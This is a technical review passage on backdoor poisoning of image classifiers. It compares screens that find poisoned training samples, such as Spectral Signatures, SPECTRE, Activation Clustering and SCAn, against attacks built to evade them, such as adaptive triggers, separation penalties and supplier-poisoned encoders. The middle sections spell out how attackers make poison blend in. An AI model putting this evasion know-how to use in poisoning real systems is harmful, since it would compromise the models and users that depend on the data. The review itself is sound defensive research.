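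The number of samples needed for this kind of estimate grows with the square of the number of dimensions. In SPECTRE's experiments, the representations had 4,096 dimensions, but each class had only about 5,000 samples. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the representations to the k dimensions with the most variance. If k is too small, the trigger's direction may be lost, and if it is too large, the estimate becomes unreliable. Fixing k at 20 removed none of the poison in the worst case, and fixing it at 100 removed 4%. SPECTRE instead tries many values and keeps the one that makes the samples look most anomalous, which removed at least 87.1% of the poison.

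The last step is the score. After whitening, one could use each sample's squared distance from the average, or its squared projection onto the top direction, as in Spectral Signatures. The first works badly when the poison stands out in only one direction, and the second when it stands out in several. SPECTRE uses a compromise called the quantum entropy score. For a whitened sample h, it is

score = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

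where Σ is the covariance of all the whitened samples, ‖Σ‖ is its largest variance and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. With α = 4, the direction of greatest variance gets a weight of e⁴, about 55, and a direction with the normal variance of 1 gets a weight of 1. Directions in between get intermediate weights.

Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with Spectral Signatures on images of trucks labeled as deer, with one altered pixel as the trigger. With 500 poisoned images, Spectral Signatures removed 471 and SPECTRE removed all of them. With 250, Spectral Signatures removed only 103 and the ASR after retraining was 88.0%, while SPECTRE removed 249 and the ASR was 0.1%. They also tested which of SPECTRE's steps mattered. With 125 poisoned images, it found none without whitening, 51 when they whitened with the ordinary covariance, and 124 with the robust one. This is good evidence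 that the example describes what happens in real networks.

SPECTRE performed worse on some other pairs of classes. In one attack, each poisoned image carried one of three pixels, and the test images carried all three. When the attack labeled 125 dogs as cats, SPECTRE removed only one poisoned image. When it labeled 500 planes as trucks, SPECTRE removed 374, but the ASR after retraining was still 57.6%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the two groups before the layer they examined.

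### Activation Clustering

A defender can also divide each class into two groups directly. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018; not the team behind the face-recognition attack) take the representations from the last hidden layer and reduce them to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another. They then apply k-means clustering, which places two centers, assigns each sample to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of its samples, and repeats until nothing changes.

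K-means returns two groups whether or not there is any poison, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is suspicious. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

| Test | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the group, classify it, and divide the number that get their own label by the number that get the commonest other label | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 or more |
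| Share of samples in the smaller group | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

The retraining test separates the two cases best and reveals which class the poisoned images came from. However, it requires training another model for each group it tests. It also depends on the poisoned images being mislabeled, so it may well miss a group of clean-label poison.

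Checking group size takes much less work, but the ranges for poisoned and clean classes almost touch. A class with 30% poison split 29 to 71, and one clean class split 30 to 70. Their silhouette scores overlap. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found a worse overlap, with many clean sets scoring higher than sets that included triggered images. But it tested triggers it had discovered in ordinary models, and images with a trigger planted by an attacker may separate more clearly from clean ones.

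The clustering was almost perfect when the attack was large. With 10% of each class poisoned in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it correctly classified 99.97% of samples as poisoned or clean, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no errors on a set of movie reviews in which 10% of the negative class was poisoned. Chen and colleagues also repaired a model by correcting the labels of the poisoned digits and continuing training on those samples. This cut the error on every class from over 31% to 1.6% or less and took 14 passes, compared with 80 for training from scratch.

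K-means is less suited to detecting small attacks because it works badly when the groups have very unequal sizes, as Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) point out in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*. K-means is designed to find the split that removes the most variance. In the earlier example, separating the poison removes e(1 − e)D², while cutting a bell-shaped class in half along its widest direction removes about 64% of the variance in that direction, or 1.27. With D = 10, separating the poison removes 2.91, so k-means favors that split. With D = 3, it removes only 0.26, so k-means cuts the clean images in half and leaves poison on both sides.

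Hayase and colleagues saw this kind of failure with 125 poisoned truck images among 5,000 deer images. Their version of the clustering method removed only 11 of the poisoned images, even though they gave it an unfair advantage by specifying which group contained the larger share of poison.

### SCAn

Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering judge each class in isolation. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, use the other classes to work out what a clean one should look like. Their method, SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer), treats each representation r as a sum:

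r = μ_t + ε

Here μ_t is the part that identifies class t, and ε is variation such as pose or lighting. The main assumption is that ε has the same distribution in every class, just as anyone's face can smile or turn. The defender can then estimate the covariance of ε, S, from a small set of clean images and apply it to the suspect classes.

For each class, SCAn assigns the samples to two groups at random and calculates the two averages. Using S, it finds the flat boundary that best separates them, reassigns each sample according to its side of the boundary, and repeats until the groups settle. It then calculates how much better two averages fit the class than one:

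J = sum over all samples of [d²(r, μ_class) − d²(r, μ_group)]

where d is the Mahalanobis distance calculated with S. Two averages nearly always fit better than one, so a positive J isn't suspicious in itself. SCAn standardizes J and measures how far each class lies from the median class, in units of the typical deviation. It flags any class that scores above e², about 7.4.

Tang and colleagues designed SCAn to detect backdoors whose trigger works only on images from one source class. To learn such a backdoor, the model has to use the image's ordinary features along with the trigger, which brings poisoned and clean representations closer together. They trained 1,376 models with these backdoors on a 43-class set of German traffic signs. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the poisoned classes, Activation Clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of the clean classes, while SCAn flagged 0.15%. Neither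 method flagged any clean classes at that setting when tested against ordinary backdoors.

Each of these attacks used 800 poisoned images, while the average class in the dataset has about 912 images, so the poison often made up close to half of the target class. The results provide little evidence of how well SCAn works when only a few percent of a class is poisoned.

SCAn also needs some clean data, but a set equal to 0.3% of the dataset was enough, and the method still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images were poisoned. SCAn looks for unusual classes, so an attacker can weaken it by targeting many classes at once. With a 1% clean set, it began to miss poisoned classes when there were eight or more triggers, each with its own target. Guo and colleagues add that SCAn fails when every poisoned image has a different trigger, probably because the poisoned images then vary in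 a way that clean ones don't.

### The four methods on the same attacks

Qi and colleagues ran all four screens on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, about 3% of the target class. The first three columns give elimination rates, and the last gives the sacrifice rate on a dataset with no poison.

| Method | BadNets | Blended trigger | Clean-label | Clean data lost when there is no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
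| Spectral Signatures | 98.0% | 53.8% | 94.4% | 15.0% |
| Activation Clustering | 100% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 0% | 66.7% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 96.4% | 100% | 1.5% |

All four find a simple patch, so a good result on BadNets is a weak recommendation. SPECTRE is clearly the best of the four here. The figures are averages over three runs, and 33.3% and 66.7% probably mean that a screen found all the poison in one or two runs and nothing in the rest. (Qi and colleagues also built attacks specifically to blend in, and those evaded all four.)

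Removing most of the poison doesn't guarantee a safe model. Spectral Signatures removed 94.4% of the clean-label poison, leaving about eight poisoned images, but the attack success rate after retraining still averaged 40.8%.

### Choosing how much to delete, and from where

Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE both require the user to guess the poison rate. Suppose a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 clean images and 250 poisoned ones. A Spectral Signatures user who assumes a 1% rate deletes 75 images from the class, leaving at least 175 poisoned ones. A user who assumes 10% deletes 750 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 7,250 of those 7,500 images are clean. Guessing too high is usually safer than guessing too low, since leftover poisoned images can preserve the backdoor.

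The factor of 1.5 matters less than the guess of how many images are poisoned. In three attacks that Hayase and colleagues examined, deleting more images than were poisoned hardly changed how much poison SPECTRE found. The extra half allows for clean images that happen to score highly.

Screening depends on the poisoned share of the target class, which can be far higher than the poisoned share of the whole dataset. ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs, has roughly 1,280 images in each of its 1,000 classes. Poisoning 0.1% of the dataset with a single target class would add about as many images to that class as it already has. A screen that always deletes the smaller group could then delete the clean images.

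Since the defender doesn't know the target class, they have to test every class. Spectral Signatures deletes samples from each class whether or not it is poisoned. This explains its 15.0% loss of clean samples, which is exactly what an assumed poisoning rate of 10% would produce. SPECTRE deletes samples only from the class that looks most anomalous. Hayase and colleagues report that it picked the right class in every attack with a success rate above 33%. But it always picks a class, even in a clean dataset, and an attack with two target classes would require a second round of screening.

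Activation Clustering and SCAn can judge an entire class clean, but testing more classes raises the chance of at least one false alarm. If SCAn's false-alarm rate of 0.15% held independently for each class, that chance would be about 6% for a clean dataset with 43 classes and about 78% for one with 1,000.

Screening can discard clean data with only a small drop in average accuracy. When Spectral Signatures discarded 15% of the clean CIFAR-10 data, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%. But the discarded images are the unusual ones, and average accuracy on ordinary test images may not reflect any loss of accuracy on images like them.

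### When the second group is innocent

None of these calculations measures whether a group is malicious. Suppose 3% of the speed-limit signs in a dataset are electronic displays, and the network represents them at a distance of 10 from the painted ones. They add the same 2.91 to the variance as the poison in the earlier example, so Spectral Signatures would delete them too. The new model would then have no electronic signs to learn from, and its overall accuracy would barely change.

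Guo and colleagues observe that clean classes often split into several clusters. In a large face dataset, Tang and colleagues found that classes for people with both baby and adult photographs had higher SCAn scores than other clean classes, though still well below the poisoned ones.

Two experiments with merged classes had more reassuring results, but neither shows what happens to a rare subtype in a clean class, because both used large subtypes and included real poison. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets", poisoned it with cars, and found that Spectral Signatures still removed all the poison. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 and still separated poisoned from clean samples with about 99.9% accuracy. They suggest that training does not require a network to learn differences within a class, but does require it to distinguish the class the poison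 came from.

A screen can also delete ordinary clean images and leave the poison, so the number of deletions doesn't show whether the backdoor is gone. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Spectral Signatures flagged 135 of 800 images, but for most pairs of classes these included none of the 100 poisoned images. In one case from Hayase and colleagues, Spectral Signatures removed about 188 clean deer images and none of the 125 poisoned truck images. The backdoor survived retraining, and its ASR rose from 62.7% to 83.4%. Some of that rise may be chance, because the deletions raised the poison's share of the class only from 2.4% to 2.5% and each ASR comes from a single training run.

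The defender should therefore look at what a screen has selected before deleting it. Chen and colleagues average the images in each group or tile them into a mosaic. In their poisoned speed-limit class, this revealed a group of stop signs with a sticky note on them. For text, they list each group's main topics, which showed that the poisoned "negative" reviews contained words like "good" and "fun". A faint trigger in correctly labeled examples would be much harder to recognize this way.

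Guo and colleagues propose a check that needs no human inspection. They subtract the average representation of known clean samples in the class from that of the suspicious group, then add the difference to the representations of clean samples from other classes. If the model now misclassifies most of them, the group probably carries a trigger. A legitimate subtype should usually pass, because adding the difference between electronic and painted speed-limit signs to a stop sign shouldn't make the model classify it as a speed limit. The check needs a small set of trusted samples for every class, and it can only assess groups that the clustering has found.

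## How poisoned data is made to blend in, and what that costs the attacker

A screen that looks for a second group works only if the poisoned samples form one. They usually do, and Qi and colleagues suggested that this is because the trigger's signal is overpowering and the model learns it as a separate shortcut. An attacker who wants the poison to blend in therefore has to use a weaker signal or stop the model from learning a simple shortcut. Both tend to make the backdoor less reliable.

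### How strong the signal has to be

The linear model that explained the trigger's influence earlier also shows where this trade-off comes from. Let m be the evidence for the true class in a clean image and b the trigger's push towards the target class. In the earlier notation, m = (w_s − w_t) · x and b = (w_t − w_s) · Δ. If the model fits its training labels by a margin of at least τ, then every poisoned image requires

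b ≥ m + τ

Suppose τ is 1 and m ranges from 1 to 9 among stop signs. An attacker who poisons stop signs at random will include some with m close to 9, so the model has to learn a push of about 10. That is enough to make the model classify any stop sign as a speed-limit sign, but it also moves the poisoned samples far from the clean ones. If the attacker poisons only unclear stop signs, with m no higher than 3, a push of 4 is enough. The poisoned samples then stand out less, but the trigger fails on every stop sign with m above 4.

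The numbers are invented and real networks aren't linear, but most of the published attacks show some version of this pattern.

### Adding a penalty for separation

An attacker who runs the training can reduce the separation directly. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, added a second, smaller network called a discriminator, which tries to tell from a representation whether the image carried the trigger. They trained the main network to minimise

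classification error − λ × discriminator's error

so that it learns the backdoor while making the discriminator as inaccurate as possible. The constant λ sets how much weight the hiding gets.

Tan and Shokri put a white square on 5% of the images in CIFAR-10 and in a German traffic-sign dataset, and tested two network designs on each. With ordinary training, the Spectral Signatures defense left at most 2.4% of the poison in the data, and the attack success rate after retraining was 1.5% or lower. With the penalty, the defense left between 47% and 69% of the poison, and the attack success rate was between 90% and 97%.

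In three of the four cases, the screen did worse than deleting images at random. On the traffic signs, for example, the poison made up 46% of the target class, and the screen deleted 69% of the class. Random deletion would have left about 31% of the poison, but the screen left 54% with one network and 69% with the other. It evidently used a direction in which the clean images were more extreme than the poisoned ones.

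Activation Clustering also failed, though less uniformly. Tan and Shokri scored its clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect split and about 0 for a random one. The index was at least 0.979 for the ordinary backdoors but ranged from 0.0006 to 0.642 with the penalty. Even at 0.642, deleting the more heavily poisoned cluster left a backdoor with an attack success rate of 74.3%.

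However, these screens used representations from the attacker's own model. A defender who holds the dataset would normally train her own model without the penalty, and images with a white square would then probably separate from clean ones as clearly as usual. The attack is a much bigger problem for someone who receives a finished model and trusts its representations.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) supports this reading. It tests a defence that trains separate branches of a network on poisoned and clean features, against an attack that makes the two kinds of features similar. The attacked CIFAR-10 model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 80.84% but a clean accuracy of only 75.58%, low enough to make many users suspicious. With the defence, ASR fell to 1.90% and clean accuracy rose to 90.03%. The paper's explanation is that when a special penalty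 enforces the hiding, the hiding transfers poorly to training without that penalty.

Later attacks measure the difference between the two groups directly. *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2021) uses the sliced-Wasserstein distance, which projects both groups onto a line, sorts the projected values, pairs them in order and averages the gaps, then repeats this for other lines. If one group projects to 1, 2 and 3 and the other to 2, 4 and 6, the gaps are 1, 2 and 3, which average 2. Training that shrinks this distance brings the groups' averages, spread and shape closer together. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) links this kind of hiding to how similar the backdoor task is to the model's main task, which fits the second explanation for separation. *DEFEAT* (2022) also restricts the representations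 during training.

Blending in at one layer doesn't protect a backdoor from every defence. In tests on CIFAR-10 by He and colleagues, the Wasserstein attack's success rate fell from 88.5% to about 21% after either of two repairs that don't look for clusters, one that reconstructs the trigger and one that prunes neurons. Tan and Shokri found that 30 passes of extra training were enough to get past the two data screens, but evading a pruning defence took 1,000.

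### Encoders trained without labels

Many developers now download an encoder, a network that turns images into representations, and train a small classifier on top of it. Encoders are often trained by self-supervised learning, which uses no labels that an attacker could falsify. *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) considers a malicious supplier who controls the encoder's training. The supplier trains the encoder alongside a generator that makes a different faint trigger for each image. One penalty in the training discourages differences between the poisoned and clean representations in mean, variance and overall distribution.

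With an encoder trained on STL-10 and a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.67%. Clean accuracy was 84.15%, slightly above the 83.22% for a clean encoder. Beatrix, a detector that looks for unusual relationships between activations, was over 96.9% accurate against an older encoder attack but under 50% accurate against DSBA, which is no better than guessing. The main drawback Wang and colleagues report is training time, which was about ten hours on one GPU, twice as long as for the older attack.

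The evidence that poisoned and clean samples mix is weaker. It is mainly a two-dimensional plot in which they form a single cluster, but two groups that overlap in two dimensions can be far apart in a third. Wang and colleagues report no silhouette score or linear probe, and they didn't test Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering, SCAn or SPECTRE. Removing the distribution penalty changed the ASR only from 99.67% to 99.51%, so hiding the poisoned samples apparently has almost no effect on the attack's success. But they don't report how much the penalty improved the hiding.

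Attackers who can only poison an encoder's training data succeed less often. Wang and colleagues cite attack success rates of 61.90% and 84.63% for two earlier attacks of this kind, and say these attacks gave up some success for better stealth.

### Plausible labels

A poison-only attacker can influence which images and labels the model sees, but not how it trains. The obvious way to disguise the poison is to label it correctly. Abbasi and colleagues describe this clean-label poison as lying on or near the ordinary data and evading simple label checks and basic spectral filters.

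A correct label makes a poisoned image less suspicious to a human reviewer, but it doesn't bring the network's representations of poisoned and clean images closer together. Qi and colleagues tested a well-known clean-label attack that Turner, Tsipras and Mądry published in 2019. Its poisoned samples had a silhouette score of 0.40, compared with 0.26 for a blended trigger with wrong labels, so the mislabelled images were better hidden. SPECTRE removed all of the clean-label poison. Clean-label attackers degrade the image's ordinary content, which probably encourages the separate, dominant signal that screens detect.

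*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* uses poisoned images that look like ordinary members of the target class. Small changes to each image's pixels give it nearly the same representation as a triggered image from another class. A model that learns the poisoned image's label therefore also learns to put triggered images in the target class, even though the trigger never appears in the dataset. The Spectral Signatures defense mostly failed to detect these poisoned images. However, the attacker must be able to predict the victim's representations, so the attack suits cases where the victim fine-tunes a publicly available model.

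He and colleagues tested the hidden-trigger and clean-label attacks on models that the victim fine-tunes, with one source class and one target class. On CIFAR-10, the hidden-trigger attack succeeded 81.9% of the time and the clean-label attack 90.3%. A defence that reconstructs the trigger reduced both rates to below 10%.

### Borderline images

He et al. tested a version of the strategy in the linear example, where the attacker chooses unclear stop signs. They trained a model on clean data and selected images for which it gave the true and target classes similar probabilities. They left the triggers unchanged and compared the results with those from randomly selected images, at a poison rate of 0.2% on CIFAR-10.

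| Attack | Selection | ASR without a defence | ASR after Spectral Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Random | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| BadNets | Borderline | 93.6% | 20.2% |
| Blended trigger | Random | 89.7% | 43.7% |
| Blended trigger | Borderline | 86.5% | 55.7% |

The attacker loses a few percentage points if no one screens the data but gains more than ten if someone does. But 20.2% is a poor result for an attacker, and the benefit shrinks when the victim trains a different kind of network from the one the attacker used to choose the images. With VGG-16, BadNets reached only 11.8% after screening.

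He and colleagues also extended their analysis of disc-shaped classes to the attack's success rate. A poisoned sample is harder to detect the closer it is to the centre of the target class, but the attack succeeds more often the closer the sample is to the centre of its true class, and it can't be close to both. The exception is a sample that still lies deep inside its true class after the attacker adds the trigger. The model may treat that sample as noise and learn nothing from it, in which case a borderline image is both stealthier and more effective.

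### Triggered images with the right labels

Choosing better images reduced the separation but did not eliminate it. Qi and colleagues note that earlier attacks designed to suppress separation all required control of the training. The closest option for an attacker who could only poison the data was Tang and colleagues' TaCT, whose trigger works only on images from one source class, but SPECTRE also removed all of its poison. It was an open question whether an attacker could evade these screens through the data alone.

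Their answer was to add the trigger to images from every class and give only some of them the target label. The rest keep their correct labels. In the linear model, a triggered image with a correct label and evidence m′ for its class requires

b ≤ m′ − τ

This limits how strongly the trigger can push. If one such image has m′ = 5, b can't exceed 4, but a poisoned image with m = 6 needs b to be at least 7. No value of b satisfies both, so a linear model would have to change how it weights the images' own content. A deep network can do the same in more complicated ways. Because the attacker chose at random which images to mislabel, no simple rule about the trigger explains the labels. The network has to combine the trigger with details of each picture, which moves the poisoned representations back among the others.

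TaCT also includes triggered images with correct labels, but only from classes other than the source. The network can fit these with a simple rule that looks for the source class and the trigger together, and the poisoned images still separate from the clean ones.

Correct labels weaken the backdoor as well as its signal, so Qi and colleagues used weaker, varied versions of the trigger in the training data and a stronger one at test time, as in the 2017 face-recognition attack. In the example, a push of 4 during training could become a push of 10 at test time. Varying the trigger also scatters the poisoned samples, making them less likely to form a compact group.

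The earlier comparison of the four screens comes from the main experiment, which used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-20, a small network. Every attack used 150 poisoned images with the target label. Adaptive-Blend, which uses a blended trigger, added 150 triggered images with correct labels, and Adaptive-Patch, which uses small patches, added 300 such images.

| Attack | ASR without a defence | Silhouette score | Poison SPECTRE removed | ASR after SPECTRE |
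|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 0.47 | 100% | 0.8% |
| Dynamic (trigger varies by image) | 97.5% | 0.44 | 99.8% | 7.7% |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 0.40 | 100% | 1.6% |
| ISSBA (trigger varies by image) | 95.3% | 0.39 | 100% | 1.0% |
| TaCT (one source class) | 96.5% | 0.29 | 100% | 1.7% |
| Blended trigger | 89.0% | 0.26 | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 0.11 | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 0.09 | 0% | 94.8% |

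The other screens did no better. Spectral Signatures removed 13.3% of the Adaptive-Blend poison and 10.0% of the Adaptive-Patch poison, while Activation Clustering and SCAn removed none of the poison from either attack. Clean accuracy was 91.6% with Adaptive-Blend and 91.5% with Adaptive-Patch, compared with 92.0% for a model trained without poison.

The test was fair, and if anything it favoured the defences, because Qi and colleagues trained models with and without random alterations to the images and reported whichever result was better for the defender. The new patches alone do not explain the Adaptive-Patch result, since SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison when the same patches were used without correctly labelled triggered images. The larger total number of triggered images does not explain the adaptive attacks' results either. When the ordinary attacks used 300 poisoned images, SPECTRE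 removed at least 98.7% of them (for TaCT, the 300 included 150 with correct labels).

### What it cost

Adaptive-Blend's ASR was 12.5 percentage points below that of the ordinary blended attack. The gap grows as the attacker adds more triggered images with correct labels:

| Correctly labelled triggered images | ASR without a defence | Poison SPECTRE removed | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
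| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

(In the last two rows the ASR is higher after screening than before. That is probably random variation between training runs, since SPECTRE found no poison to remove.)

Beyond about 200 images, the attack keeps getting less successful without getting any better at evading SPECTRE. The first row also shows that the weaker, varied triggers aren't enough without the correct labels. The correctly labelled images aren't enough without those triggers either. When Qi and colleagues kept these images but used the same full trigger throughout, the undefended ASR was 52.1% and SPECTRE reduced it to 32.5%.

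Adaptive-Patch seems to sacrifice little effectiveness for its stealth, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.5%. However, a person is more likely to notice a patch than a faint pattern over the whole image. A defence that reconstructs the trigger from the finished model also cut Adaptive-Patch's ASR to 2.2%, though it hardly affected Adaptive-Blend.

An attacker also has to keep the amount of poison within a fairly narrow range. With 50 mislabelled images, Adaptive-Blend's ASR was only 18.1%, and Adaptive-Patch's was 75.1%. With 1,000, both attacks became much easier to detect, because a pattern that appears so often gives the model a strong signal despite the correct labels. The right range may be hard to find without knowing the size of the victim's dataset or how she will train on it. Using less poison is also not enough on its own to avoid detection. SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of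 the ordinary blended poison when there were only 50 images of it.

Results on other data and networks support the same conclusion, but less strongly. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, SPECTRE removed all of the ordinary blended poison and none of the adaptive version, while the ASR fell from 93.1% to 60.8%. On German traffic signs, it removed none of the poison from either Adaptive-Blend or the ordinary blended attack, so this result is weak evidence for the adaptive method. Spectral Signatures removed 74.4% of the Adaptive-Patch poison on the traffic signs, but also a quarter of the clean data. It also removed more than half of the poison from both adaptive attacks on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10.

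Qi and colleagues fitted the linear boundary that best separates poisoned from clean representations. The two groups were much closer together under the adaptive attacks than under ordinary ones, but their distributions still differed. Fitting this boundary, like any linear probe, requires knowing which samples are poisoned. Some of the difference may also be due to overfitting, because they appear to have plotted the same samples they used to fit the boundary.

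Separation is therefore not inevitable, even when the attacker can change only the data. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not make poisoned and clean samples completely indistinguishable, and they leave open whether such an attacker can. Any remaining difference could let a better screen detect the poison. For now, a clean result from one of these four screens is weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

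### Later tests

The adaptive attacks have become a standard test for new defences, but independent confirmation of the original figures is hard to find. He and colleagues report results for both attacks with randomly chosen images. For each attack, their average ASRs without a defence, after Spectral Signatures and after trigger reconstruction match those of Qi and colleagues to one decimal place, even though they name a different network, ResNet-18. Six averages are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so these results shouldn't count as a replication.

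Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, provide better evidence that correctly labelled triggered images help an attacker. They added these images for a different purpose, to stop a trigger meant for one source class from affecting images of other classes, and then tested detectors that examine only the finished model. On CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger, their own detector found the backdoor and its target class in 96% of trials without the correctly labelled images and 70% with them. An older detector's rate fell from 94% to 48%. Each percentage comes from 50 trials on just ten models, so small differences mean little, but these are large. The images seem to weaken the backdoor's trace in the model as well as the grouping in its representations.

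Yang and colleagues also tried a trigger that resembles the target class. The target was "dog", and the trigger was a small piece of a dog's face blended into each picture. A model could in principle treat this as more evidence of a dog, without needing a separate shortcut. The ASR ranged from 88.33% to 100% depending on how strongly they blended the patch, but their detector succeeded in at least 90% of trials at every strength. They report that the detector also does well against Adaptive-Blend. Neither result shows whether screening the training data would have found the poison.

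*Poison in the Well* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes almost the opposite approach. Its attack, ShadowPrint, adjusts the trigger in advance so that triggered images have representations similar to one another, rather than moving poisoned samples towards clean ones. This leaves the victim's model with much less to learn. Poisoning five images, or 0.01% of CIFAR-10, was enough for attack success rates (ASRs) above 95%, whether the images were labelled correctly or not. When the attacker had no access to the training data or the model's design, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 91.3% for one network and 85.9% for another.

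Three detectors, including Beatrix, flagged less than 12% of ShadowPrint's samples. Feng and colleagues didn't test the four clustering screens, which are designed to detect tight groups of poisoned samples. But five images are only 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 class. At that share, the trigger in the earlier lighting example would have to shift the samples by about 32, rather than 5.9, before Spectral Signatures picked its direction. ShadowPrint may therefore escape that screen because it poisons so few images, even if they blend in badly.

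## Screening data when poisoned samples do not form a separate group

Poisoned samples that a clustering screen misses may still be detectable. The model may learn them unusually quickly, or an outside model may predict different labels for them. Their representations may change in unusual ways from layer to layer, or the model's predictions for them may hardly change when the inputs are altered. Each of these signals depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to break, so a defender needs to know what that assumption is.

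### How quickly the model learns a sample

Poisoned samples are often easy to learn because they all follow the same rule. During training, each sample pushes the model's weights in some direction. If 100 samples each push by 1 unit in the same direction, the total is 100 units, but if their directions are random, the total is typically about 10. Clean images of a class vary a lot, so their pushes partly cancel, while a fixed trigger produces nearly the same push every time.

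Anti-Backdoor Learning (2021) relies on this difference. It trains the model briefly and sets aside the samples with the lowest loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the sample's label. It then continues training while deliberately making the model worse at predicting those samples' labels.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested it against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*. It cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 1.1% for BadNets and 4.4% for a blended trigger, but left it at 81.2% for WaNet. The ASR was still 99.6% and 100% for two attacks that change only the labels, where the training images contain no added pattern for the model to learn quickly.

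The method sets samples aside even when none are poisoned, which can substantially reduce accuracy. In tests on clean CIFAR-10 data in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, accuracy fell from 91.19% to 70.35%.

That paper's own defence uses the speed of learning differently. Before training, the defender adds a small decoy branch that runs straight from the input to the classifier, alongside the main network. The decoy learns the simple trigger first, and the defender deletes it after training. The combined prediction during training is

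P = w_main P_main + w_decoy P_decoy

The weights depend on each branch's entropy E, which is high when the branch is uncertain:

w_main = E_main / (E_main + E_decoy)

If the main network has an entropy of 0.9 and the decoy 0.1, the main network gets a weight of 0.9. It can therefore still learn easy clean images that the decoy learned first. Extra penalties push the main network and the decoy towards different representations and predictions, to stop the main network from learning the backdoor as well.

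Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence left an average ASR of 0.48%. Accuracy on clean data with no poison fell only from 91.19% to 90.37%, and training took 27% longer than usual. The target class lost more accuracy than the others, reaching 84.4% after the defence compared with 90.8% in a model trained on clean data.

The paper also tested the defence against three attackers who know about it. One makes poisoned samples slower to learn, and another makes them harder for the decoy to learn. Both attacks succeeded over 99% of the time without the defence and at most 0.01% of the time with it. These attackers tuned their triggers on their own copies of the model, and the triggers apparently worked less well on the new model the defender trained. The third attack, mentioned earlier, makes the features of poisoned and clean samples alike. It did slightly better against the defence, succeeding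 1.90% of the time.

The size of the decoy may be a bigger problem than any of these attackers. When the decoy had the recommended two blocks of layers, the ASR was 1.33% for WaNet and 1.06% for Dynamic, an attack whose trigger varies by image. With one block it was 81.71% and 86.34%, and with three it was 80.41% and 65.16%. Clean accuracy was between 88.0% and 90.1% at all three sizes, so a defender couldn't detect the failures from it. The paper recommends one block for each time the main network halves the image's resolution. A defender can test that choice by planting a faint trigger in a copy of the data and measuring whether it survives.

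### Whether an outside model agrees with the label

A self-supervised model tends to place a mislabelled image near images of its true class. A defender can therefore train such a model on the suspect images and remove or relabel any image whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different label. This works only if the poisoned images are mislabelled and the trigger does not dominate the representation.

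Xu and colleagues tested the defence that Huang and colleagues built on self-supervised learning. It cut the ASR to 2.6% for BadNets and to 1.6% and 6.9% for the two label-only attacks. But two of the three clean-label attacks still succeeded more than 97% of the time, and the blended trigger succeeded every time. A blended pattern covers the whole image, so the random alterations used in self-supervised training probably damage it less than they damage a small patch. The defence took about seven and a half hours, compared with 17 minutes to train an ordinary model.

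Xu and colleagues avoid most of that cost by using CLIP, the image and caption model, which can classify images without further training. They give each sample two scores:

S_CLIP = −log p_CLIP(label)

S_model = −log p_model(label)

Suppose CLIP gives "speed limit" a probability of 1% for a stop sign with a yellow square. S_CLIP is then 4.6, compared with about 0.1 for a clean image whose label gets 90%. The second score, S_model, comes from a model trained on the suspect data for five passes. A clean-label sample would have a normal S_CLIP, but the suspect model may have learned it unusually well, which would make S_model very low.

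The method treats a sample as poisoned if it is in the top 10% on S_CLIP or the bottom 10% on S_model, and as clean if it is outside both the top 20% on S_CLIP and the bottom 20% on S_model. It then trains the model further on the clean samples, while making it unlearn the labels of the suspected poisoned samples and move towards CLIP's predictions for those images.

On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average ASR over the eleven attacks from 97.2% to 0.2% and raised average clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.2%. Splitting the data and repairing the model took less than three minutes. However, the suspicious group always contains between 10% and 20% of the dataset, even when nothing is poisoned, so its size is not evidence of an attack.

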